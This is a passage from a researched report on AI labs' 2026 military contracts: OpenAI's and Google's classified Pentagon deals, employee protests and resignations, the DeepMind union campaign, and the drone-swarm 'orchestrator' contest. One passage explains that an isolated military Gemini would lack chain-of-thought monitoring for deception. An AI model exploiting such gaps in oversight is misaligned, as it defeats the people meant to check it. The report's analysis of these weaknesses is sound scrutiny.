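The timing of the reversal looks suspicious, but it would look the same if OpenAI had noticed a genuine mistake. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and the February 6 signature may belong to another text with the same version number. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because the word "active" leaves open whether an earlier contract contained the phrase.

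The documents show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording. They also show that special models remained part of the deal. The classified agreement of February 27 has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The documents do not show whether OpenAI delivered such a model, how often it refuses, or what it refuses. Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards", but it could also mean no more refusals than necessary. A model that seldom refuses can still have filters around it, so the clause would not necessarily contradict OpenAI's promise never to supply "guardrails off" models. OpenAI would, however, rely more on those filters and the staff watching them.

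### Why a military version would refuse less

A lab cannot tell whether someone using its public chatbot is a chemistry student or a poisoner, so it has the model refuse some requests that are nearly always innocent. The Pentagon knows who its users are, and their jobs include planning lawful attacks. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, the chatbot refused. That refusal is sensible for a public product, but a targeting officer needs a model that will help with such requests.

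OpenAI could meet this need without changing ChatGPT for anyone else by running a separate version, or the same model with different filters, on servers only the military can access. The refusal The Intercept got months after the deal is weak evidence, based on a single prompt, that OpenAI's civilian norm has held.

### Oversight and engineers in the field

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages from the four labs' contracts, all of which provided for an exchange of expertise with the military. The February 27 agreement is the only classified deployment deal among them. It includes a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The section might describe OpenAI's right to monitor the military's use, or only the military's own supervision of the system. The released xAI and Google documents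 have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' classified agreements, which might include one.

The same agreement provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, where they "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard and says its safety researchers will be "in the loop". Under the released clause, however, the engineers' job is to help government employees set up and use the system. One person can do both jobs, but an engineer whose task is to make the product useful to a command is poorly placed to report that command. The expert consulted by the Astral Codex Ten contributors was very skeptical that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's people a meaningful role in sensitive operations. At Microsoft,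 employees close to Unit 8200 apparently did not warn headquarters, even though American secrecy law did not prevent them from doing so.

### A resignation and two senior appointments

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the deal in early March. She accepted that AI matters for national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without court oversight and weapons that kill without human approval were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). In a later post, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*, she called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost".

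Kalinowski's stated reason is good evidence that OpenAI lost at least one senior employee over the deal. Some reports overstated her role. OpenAI corrected The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), saying that she had handled hardware and operations within the robotics division and was neither its head nor a researcher. Her complaint about haste is hard to dispute, since Altman had already admitted much the same. The surveillance amendment was public by the time she left, so it evidently did not satisfy her.

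OpenAI has also recruited from the military. Retired General Paul Nakasone, who had led the NSA and Cyber Command, joined its board in June 2024, months before the company partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. In November 2026 it hired Dan Driscoll to advise governments and companies on using AI for national security. Driscoll had promoted cheap battlefield drones and commercial software in the Army before resigning as its secretary two months earlier, after reported clashes with Hegseth. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a professor of information technology who sees the hire as part of a trend toward government business. Also in November, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI and helped the alliance's operators build AI agents during an exercise, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access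 to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026).

### OpenAI's case for signing

OpenAI argues that it can protect its red lines better by taking part in the program. It says other labs weakened the safeguards on their national security models and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record supports this for Anthropic, whose contract set firm limits that the company could neither monitor nor enforce. A lab that runs the servers, updates the filters and keeps staff nearby might prevent more misuse than one that has refused and left. Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier models off classified networks, so if OpenAI's safeguards work as described, they are an improvement on contract limits that nobody monitors.

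Critics respond that outsiders can't check OpenAI's assurances. EFF wrote that secret agreements and technical assurances have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies, and called OpenAI's hopes "very naïve". Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* argues that OpenAI gave the Pentagon what it wanted and undercut Anthropic, but doubts that any contract could have prevented misuse without laws from Congress. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, likewise calls "regulation by contract" an inadequate way to govern military AI.

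OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing the clause that lets it control its safeguards, or by giving an example of a lawful request that those safeguards would block. Even then, the Pentagon could later demand looser terms, as it did with Anthropic, and OpenAI has seen that refusing can harm a company.

OpenAI also said it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, four days after OpenAI announced its deal.

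## Google's return to military work and the objections of its staff

In February 2025, Google removed the ban on weapons work that the Maven protesters had won in 2018. OpenAI had dropped its own ban on military use in January 2024. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Employees fought the agreement with petitions, a detailed counterproposal, resignations and a campaign to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab, but so far they have not changed its terms.

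### Project Nimbus

In 2021, well before Google rewrote its principles, it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to build data centers in Israel and sell cloud services to its public bodies. The contract bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government entities, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Microsoft was able to cut off Unit 8200 because its ordinary terms of service allowed it to, but Google had given up that power in its contract. If an Israeli agency had used Nimbus for the kind of surveillance that Google's principles then ruled out, the company would have had no obvious way to stop it.

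Google has said that it does not direct its work for Israel at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" for weapons or intelligence. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Google's full set of cloud AI tools, including face detection and object tracking, was available to Israeli departments, among them the Ministry of Defense. These can both be true, because a customer may be able to use the tools for more than the contract's stated purpose. Further leaks in October 2025 indicated that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to alert Israel if law enforcement anywhere ordered them to hand over Israel's data.

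In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google offices in New York and California, and Google fired dozens of people. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London later brought a legal claim, alleging that Google dismissed him and discriminated against his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. He had handed out flyers asking colleagues "Is your paycheck worth this?" and urged them to unionize, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. Google disputes his account and had concluded that he resigned. If he wins, employees in Britain who protest against military work may have legal protection that the people fired in 2024 lacked.

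### How Google removed the ban

On February 4, 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote a post announcing new AI Principles. They dropped the old list of banned applications, which had included weapons and some surveillance. Google justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies that share their values should work with governments, including on national security. Google would now judge each project by whether its likely benefits substantially outweighed its harms.

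The timing suggests that Google made the change so it could pursue contracts it wanted. OpenAI had already dropped its ban, American defense agencies were already using Claude, and Google won its own Pentagon contract five months later. The Pentagon did not demand "any lawful use" until January 2026, so that demand cannot explain the change.

The old weapons ban might not have blocked the later agreement, because injuring people is not the "principal purpose" of a general-purpose model like Gemini. The surveillance ban would have been harder to get around. But employees had also been able to cite the list when they challenged their managers, and after February 2025 they could cite only Google's promise to weigh costs and benefits. One DeepMind employee recalled how much the company had emphasized "the principles, the red lines" when they joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind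 Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. The union campaign began when Google removed the ban, according to the same report.

### A campaign aimed at one executive

The most detailed account of the opposition inside Google is *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, who was a research scientist at Google DeepMind at the time. It gives the view of one participant, who did not stop the deal and says openly whom he blames.

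In January 2026, after federal officers shot dead Renée Good and Alex Pretti, Turner began trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to the parts of the Department of Homeland Security involved. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, he shifted to trying to keep Google out of a similar deal.

He doubted a conventional protest would work. Google had ignored a large petition on immigration enforcement, and its executives had probably prepared for sit-ins and strikes. He thought even a hundred research engineers could quit without much effect, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. A pact among several senior people could also fail, because management could offer some of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest would no longer know who was still committed. So he looked for one person whose departure would hurt Google badly, and chose Jeff Dean,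 its chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and had publicly criticized the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 26 Turner urged colleagues in DeepMind's discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 people responded with a heart, and he wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, more than 250 employees had petitioned Dean to fight for limits. On surveillance, they asked for protection only for Americans, to match Anthropic's terms. Turner later regretted this, and it does seem a small demand from the staff of a lab headquartered in London.

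In March, senior managers told Turner not to worry because Google's leaders would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo predicting that they would, citing Google's many government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of giving way when less was at stake. The memo did not convince the managers, but Google's leaders did sign such a deal.

The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials had their own doubts about relying on Google because it had walked away from Maven, and that the support Dean and other Google researchers gave Anthropic in court had added to their concern. Turner takes some credit for that hesitation, but it may not have helped his cause, since a customer who suspects that a supplier will back out has more reason to insist on a contract without conditions.

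Turner also sought outside help. At a conference in Paris, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to speak up for AI companies under government pressure. Turner writes that Russell agreed on stage to push his organization, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, for a statement and promised a poll of its members, but that neither happened. Turner sees this as a failure of nerve, which may well be too harsh. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms the day after the exchange, and the association told him that a statement was less necessary after that. He answers that Google did not sign for another two months, which left plenty of time to lobby it, even privately.

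### The 25-page counterproposal

By mid-March Turner had written, partly on vacation days, a 25-page framework that Google could offer the Pentagon in place of "all lawful use". He expected Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to deflect a general plea with a vague promise, so he wanted Dean to have exact wording to ask for.

The contract language would have barred AI from targeting people without human control and from untargeted profiling, which means drawing conclusions about individuals, such as whether they dislike the government, without a specific reason to examine them. It would still have allowed uses such as missile defense. Turner tried to avoid the weaknesses lawyers had found in Anthropic's two limits and included audits that would respect military secrecy.

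A seven-person review body inside Google, appointed by the company's chief scientist, would have advised on contracts. The cloud division, which sells to the military, would have held two seats, and nobody could have reviewed their own deals. The body could have delayed a contract by no more than ten days, and its deliberations would have been legally privileged.

The proposed body would have had no veto. Pichai could overrule it, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would have to disclose that he had. To dissolve it, executives would have to give notice and reveal any unresolved breaches it had found. Turner designed this rule so that nobody could drop the new safeguards as quietly as Google had dropped those in its 2018 principles. He also included provisions that he expected to trade away, such as the body's right to appeal to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

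Specialists in military and surveillance law read the draft, and one called it "actually pretty good". Turner brought it to a lunch with Dean on March 17 and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has not disclosed the rest of the conversation. On April 1, Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the framework but said an answer would take months. The senior staff then stopped replying, and Google signed its deal before anyone had given Hassabis an assessment.

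Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the framework, and that xAI would have supplied its model regardless. He hoped Google would walk away, perhaps together with OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI had signed on February 27, two weeks before the draft was ready, so the chance for the three companies to refuse together had mostly passed.

The design had weaknesses. Audits on a classified network would have needed the Pentagon's consent, and without them the review body would have known little about how the military used Gemini. It also relied on the chief scientist to appoint a sound body, and Dean left Google in August, so a successor would soon have been filling its vacancies. The disclosure rule was still clever, because it would have let staff know if Google's executives changed their minds, even though it could not have stopped them.

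### The agreement of April 2026

Just before Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse. They argued that the only way to keep Google from becoming associated with inhumane uses was "to reject any classified workloads". About 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. Turner signed too, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong place to draw the line. The demand was broad, as it would have excluded cyber defense along with targeting. But it was enforceable, because Google can decide whether to enter a classified network far more easily than it can control how Gemini is used there.

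News of the agreement broke on April 27. Turner learned of it at 11:45 that night from a group chat, and says Google never announced it internally.

According to Breese, the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, Turner wrote that Google also "can't veto usage" and must modify its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards. If both descriptions are accurate, Google gave up the only control that could still work on a network it cannot monitor. Many of the Pentagon's requests may be reasonable, but a lab that must make such changes on request no longer decides which safeguards to keep.

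The agreement states its limits only as things that "should not" happen, and Turner says this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider used similar language in April, when she said Google remained committed to a consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human ...". "Appropriate" is as vague here as in Directive 3000.09, and it is unclear from her sentence whether oversight would also make mass surveillance acceptable. Crider added that Google was proud to support national security alongside other leading labs. Fortune reported that several competitors had accepted similar terms, which gives Google some protection from criticism.

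Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning that its software could send requests to Gemini and receive answers but not obtain the model itself. An ordinary customer's requests pass through Google's servers, where Google can check them for misuse. Turner guesses that for the classified version, Google instead installs machines running Gemini inside a secure government facility that has no connection back to the company. His guess is plausible because the rules for secret data require isolation from commercial networks.

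If Turner is right, the military version of Gemini also lacks one of DeepMind's main protections against a model that misbehaves by itself, which is monitoring its chain of thought. This is the series of intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. The steps do not always reflect what drives the answer, but they are informative enough that DeepMind's policy on severe AI risks discusses monitoring them for signs of deception. Turner expects that nobody trained to do this would be present in a military data center, though he hopes the government will train such people. Until then, Gemini might have the weakest supervision where it has access to some of the most sensitive systems. This objection applies even if one trusts the Pentagon completely, because it concerns what the model might do by itself.

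### Trust and a seat at the table

Hassabis has defended Google's course by saying that its values are intact and that people like him are present when it makes decisions. In an interview after the 2025 change, he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He believes Google needs to work with democratic governments and says it still reviews the work it takes on.

Hassabis's trust in people over rules comes from experience. By his account, the 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google barred any use of DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. He later tried to move DeepMind into a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning it would not depend on anyone's good faith. He then decided to build "trust that was actually useful" and to take part in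 the discussion whenever a safety issue came up. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

This argument has some merit. Boards often know less than executives do, and an executive whom Pichai trusts can stop a bad project early, without publicity. Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which suggests that its internal process can still block work on weapons. Outsiders cannot know what Hassabis prevented, and Turner himself concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse.

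But the claim that nothing has changed is hard to defend, because it holds only if "principles" means Google's general aims and excludes the list of things it had promised not to do. Turner argues that a principle is a commitment made in advance, so that you cannot talk yourself out of it when the benefits start to look large. A promise to weigh each case as it comes up does not prevent this.

The classified agreement also undermines Google's weighing of benefits and harms, because the company cannot weigh uses it will never hear about. With a drone contract, Google can read in the bid what the drones are for. The drone decision is therefore weak evidence of how Google handles Gemini on classified networks, where no particular project has to go before the reviewers.

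Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist still at Google DeepMind, independently reached much the same view as Turner. In his essay "Trust is not Governance", he argues that trusting a leader's character is no substitute for rules that bind the leader. Turner adds that an executive would face the same crisis as a board, with company shares, friendships among colleagues and a self-image tied to the firm all favoring the same choice, and with less transparency. The critics have the better case, at least on the April 2026 agreement. Hassabis was part of the company's leadership, and he and several senior colleagues had signed the same pledge, yet the reported terms contain no binding limit.

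Turner is less convincing when he blames individuals. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But Dean might have made the threat and still won none. The government had just shown what it would do to a company that refused, and Pichai may have feared that more than losing his chief scientist.

Turner also argues that the deal appears to break the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. A signer could answer that a contract that doesn't forbid such weapons does not yet support them. Turner replies that Google chose not to know, and that a "blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Whether the pledge is broken depends on what the Pentagon does with Gemini, which the signers cannot find out. Turner asks them to explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it,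 or quit. They could do either of the first two with little sacrifice, and employees would then know what the pledge still means.

The 2014 condition has fared worse than the pledge. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on his recent proposals, calls its fate "a cautionary tale". The promise was easier to keep when DeepMind was a research lab with few products. DeepMind now builds Gemini, which Google sells to almost everyone, so excluding the military would cost far more. The commentary also describes Hassabis's call for a US standards body to govern frontier labs, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. He evidently thinks the industry needs outside rules, even though he prefers trust inside his own company.

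### Resignations

Turner left on June 9, 2026. He did not go to another lab, and he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He had been considering leaving since February, when he realized that Google would probably sign the deal. He believes he would have stayed a few more months if it had not, so the deal may only have hastened his departure.

At the time, he knew of one other person who had left over it. René Mayrhofer, the director for Android platform security, wrote in a farewell note that the agreement had made his departure "unavoidable", according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). He also accused Google of quietly giving up its goal of carbon neutrality because of the energy AI models use.

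Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, stopped working just after the agreement became public, using sick leave and vacation, and resigned on October 20. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and used AI to route electricity more efficiently, work she came to call "building the nice face of the devil". Her objections began with Nimbus. After she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She told Breese that when she shared news articles in internal channels, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". Google's open forums had helped the Maven protesters organize in 2018.

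Military work was the immediate reason she resigned, but her objections were broader. In her resignation letter, she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and she called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

Three public resignations are few for a company of Google's size, and fewer than the 13 or more over Maven. Others may have resigned for the same reason without saying so. Liguori had signed an agreement never to disparage the company, even after leaving, which she publicly broke. Employees bound by such a clause have good reason to keep their motives to themselves. In early November a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticize it. *DeepMind Employees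 Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google is also considering amending existing contracts. Liguori says she found no equally restrictive clause at any other frontier lab.

This is the clearest concession Google's staff have won in the dispute, and it concerns speech rather than weapons. It could still matter for safety, because former employees are often the only people able to describe what happens inside a lab.

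### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's London office voted by 98% to seek recognition, together with a second union, Unite. Only existing union members voted, so the result did not show what most of the staff wanted. The union members asked Google to restore its commitment against weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. They also wanted the US and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI. The campaign also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

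Google declined on May 20 to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. The unions then had to wait 20 working days, or longer if both sides agreed to an extension, before they could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The Communication Workers Union called the talks "an historic first".

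The talks went badly. John Chadfield, a union official, told WIRED that management had left them to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides. On November 12 the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a binding ballot, Bot Mutiny reports. The ballot would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 people. At the start of December the organizers were still preparing for the vote and hoped that more than half of the office would take part.

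Even if the staff win union recognition, they may not get to bargain over Pentagon contracts. Google told AFP in May that it had declined to bargain collectively on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). That list reflects what employees told Steinhorn is now management's legal argument, that a union may negotiate on such matters but not on which contracts the company accepts. British law largely supports this. When the arbitration committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. A voluntary deal could also have covered ethics, so Google's refusal in May may have mattered more than it seemed to.

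A recognized union could still press its case in other ways, because it would have a standing organization, regular access to management and members who could threaten to stop working on Gemini. Employees disagree about how effective such a threat would be. Some told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened the leverage staff had in 2018. Organizers told Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to labor, that DeepMind's researchers are so hard to replace that the lab has avoided layoffs for years. The organizers also want to act soon, before AI can do enough of their work for Google to manage without them.

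## Drone programs and the labs' part in them

Google has turned down at least one military project since it dropped its weapons ban. In February 2026 it left a Pentagon contest to build software that lets one person direct a swarm of drones by voice. The Pentagon had also chosen bids that involved OpenAI and xAI, and had rejected one from Anthropic. Of the military programs the labs are known to have pursued, this one brings a general-purpose model closest to a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed to let a model translate a commander's orders but not choose targets, a distinction that is harder to maintain than it sounds.

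### The Orchestrator contest

The contest opened on January 13, 2026, with up to $100 million in awards for several winners, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The unit runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes that group as essentially a new name for Replicator, a program to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly, which missed a delivery goal in August 2025.

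The Pentagon's drones usually need one trained operator each, and commanders cannot spare that many people. The "orchestrator" is supposed to let any service member command a whole group of drones by speech, text or touch. It has to work with air, ground and sea vehicles from different makers, and contestants supply only the software, according to NextGen Defense.

Companies had only 12 days to apply, and those chosen had to be ready to start testing within ten days. Testing was to run in five phases over six months, and a company that failed any phase would be eliminated. The first phase involved only software and later ones real vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report republished as NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. The later phases also call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". A defense official said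 in the announcement that the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the drones, so applicants could not have thought it was only for reconnaissance.

The contest has run well past six months. On November 19 the Pentagon said it would publish the results when the contest ended, but did not name the remaining competitors (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026)). Max Strasiser, its program manager for unmanned systems, is also the second-ranking official on the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. The winning software could therefore become a standard tool of that command. The team plans to discuss new purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to a memo Vincent obtained.

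### Which labs took part

Two defense technology companies, including Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous vehicles, named OpenAI as their AI partner, and the Pentagon selected both. OpenAI did not lead a bid. Two people familiar with the plans said that OpenAI's technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). It would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have any authority over targeting. A spokesperson said that any support from OpenAI would stay within its usage policies.

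SpaceX and xAI won a place in the contest with a joint bid. They were to work on the whole project, not just voice control, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. As far as outsiders can tell, they set no limit like OpenAI's on what their model would do. Entering the contest does not clearly break the 2018 pledge that their owner, Elon Musk, signed, as long as a human makes the final decision to kill.

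Anthropic applied in January, during its dispute with the Pentagon over red lines. Claude would have translated a commander's intent into instructions and coordinated the fleet. This was a larger role than OpenAI's, but Claude would not have made targeting or weapons decisions. A person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that Anthropic saw no conflict with its ban on fully autonomous weapons, because a human could still monitor the swarm and stop it. The company also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely.

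The Pentagon turned the bid down, and Bloomberg could not find out why. The rejection was a loss for safety as well as for Anthropic because of the research the bid proposed. Amodei was telling the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and a joint program could have tested that claim. The bid also shows that Anthropic's objection was narrow, since the company was willing to help build software for armed swarms but refused to give up its limit on fully autonomous ones.

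Google's bid succeeded, but on February 11 the company told the government that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, based on records, that an internal ethics review preceded the decision. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing" (UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*). A spokesperson later said that Google wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective" (BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*).

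The ethics review was probably a factor in Google's withdrawal. Google had submitted its proposal only a few weeks earlier, and it is hard to believe that so large a company ran short of engineers in that time. The Next Web compares the withdrawal to Project Maven, but Google's exit in 2018 was public and led to a written ban. This time Google gave the government a practical excuse, and the ethics review came to light only in late April, the day after news of its classified agreement. A refusal made this way sets no precedent that employees can cite or that a rival might feel pressed to match.

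### One order, step by step

Suppose an officer has four armed drones watching a road and tells them to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The quoted words come from a sample order in the contest's guidance for companies, which Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes. The contestants' designs are not public, but the requirements and research on similar systems suggest a sequence roughly like this:

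1. Speech recognition turns the officer's voice into text. Gunfire, engine noise or an unfamiliar accent can change a number or a place name.

2. A language model turns the text into a structured command for each drone, with a position, a power setting and a condition for doing something else. The software has to use a "universal command format", pick actions from "platform playbooks" and keep logs for later review, according to AI Spectrum India. This is the job that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed for their models. But the officer has not said what counts as a threat or what the drones should do about one. Strachan, in *Team Players*, warns that language models tend to fill such gaps with assumptions.

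3. Conventional planning software works out routes and timing. Krishnan and Ting describe this division of labor, in which a language model sketches a plan and a classical solver refines it. The solver can catch a plan that would drain a battery, but it cannot tell that a workable plan is not what the officer meant.

4. The officer checks the plan on a screen and approves it. This catches a wrong assumption only if the screen shows it. If the same language model writes the summary, it may leave out the assumption that "threat" means any truck.

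5. A truck crosses the line. Image-recognition software on a drone labels it as a threat and alerts the officer, and it may have mistaken a farmer's truck for a military one.

6. The officer looks at the video and approves or rejects an attack on that truck. If the plan in step 4 already included permission to attack, there may be no step 6.

The weapon's classification depends on the last step. The swarm is semi-autonomous if the officer approves each target, and operator-supervised if the drones attack by themselves unless the officer stops them. The spoken order, the language model and the drones could be the same in both cases.

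Accounts of a real test differ on this step. On January 8 the Pentagon ran the first experiment in a related program, Swarm Forge, in which one drone led three expendable ones into three mock tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader drone would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Auterion was in a better position to know, but a viewer of the video would have concluded that the drone chose the targets.

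Jamming makes the sequence less dependable. The contest's guidance warns that the software must work with intermittent connections and may eventually have to run on the vehicles, without cloud access. It also requires an accurate display of what signals the drones can receive and what they are doing on their own, to prevent "false assumptions of control". The display is a sensible safety requirement, but it cannot restore a lost connection. If the link fails after step 4, the drones can wait, fly home or carry on. Waiting or flying home is safer, but lets an enemy defeat the swarm by jamming it, so a commander will be tempted to authorize attacks in advance.

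### Where translation becomes targeting

Engineers can enforce the division between translation and targeting by giving the language model a list of permitted commands that leaves out "attack" and making the officer send that order through a separate channel with a personal code. A mistranslation could then send a drone to the wrong field but could not make it fire. DroneDJ (2026) reports that several people close to the contest told Bloomberg it would be critical to limit generative AI to translation and keep humans firmly in the loop.

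The division breaks down when an order refers to something the drones can see. If an officer says "hit the truck by the gate" and there are two trucks, whatever works out which one the officer means has picked the target. Krishnan and Ting describe models that combine vision and language to match such phrases to objects in a camera feed. The developer can call this translation, and legally the officer has still chosen, but the model's interpretation determines which truck the drone hits unless the software highlights that truck and waits for the officer to confirm it. The safeguard is therefore the officer's confirmation, and calling the model a translator adds little protection.

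Some newer systems have no separate translation step to restrict. Scout AI, a defense startup founded in 2024, sells an orchestrator built on a vision-language-action model, which takes in video and a written order and directly produces the robot's actions. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains that developers make such a model by taking one that already handles images and text and training it further on instructions paired with video and data from robots. Company footage shows the system on a search-and-destroy mission with a drone and a ground vehicle, according to NextGen Defense. Scout AI says its product "keeps the human at the center", but that is no substitute for specifying when a human must give approval. If the frontier labs refuse to go beyond translation, the Pentagon can turn to companies like Scout AI.

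### What the published limits allow

None of the labs' published limits clearly prohibits this work. Anthropic's limit rules out fully autonomous weapons, and the company reportedly justified its bid by saying that a human could stop the swarm. By that reasoning, a supervised weapon that finds its own targets would also be acceptable, although Anthropic's bid did not go that far. The argument is weakest when the communications link fails, because the operator can then no longer stop the drones.

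OpenAI's limit sounds stricter. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's technology may not be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems". In ordinary English, turning an officer's order into instructions for armed drones is part of directing them. But OpenAI's contract for classified networks prohibits only "independent" direction, which arguably allows this translation because the officer makes the decision. The cloud-only rule is part of that contract and may not apply to the drone contest. If OpenAI's part of the software moved onto the vehicles, the company would lose the safeguard it relies on most.

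Google withdrew in February 2026 even though it no longer had a written ban that required it to, while Anthropic applied despite having firmer written limits. A lab's published rules are therefore a poor guide to which weapons projects it will accept. Internal reviewers can be stricter than the policy, but outsiders cannot predict their decisions, and new reviewers could decide the opposite.

Before the contest began, all four labs had signed July 2025 contracts that listed "autonomous systems" among the uses for which the Pentagon hoped to refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the labs' supposed limits. The wording shows that the labs knew the Pentagon's interest extended well beyond office work. It does not by itself show that any lab broke a promise, since "autonomous systems" also covers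 unarmed supply trucks and survey drones.

### OpenAI, Anduril and defense against drones

OpenAI's first public step toward weapons relied on a different distinction, between defense and attack. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to improve systems that detect, assess and respond to hostile drones. The companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about such threats. OpenAI said the work would protect American personnel and facilities and was consistent with its policies.

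The Washington Post reported that month that some OpenAI employees had asked on an internal forum how the company would prevent the technology from being used against aircraft with people on board. Some thought the company was playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, while others supported the deal. Executives answered that the work was limited to defense, and the partnership went ahead. The dispute was much milder than the one over Maven, which had led to a mass petition.

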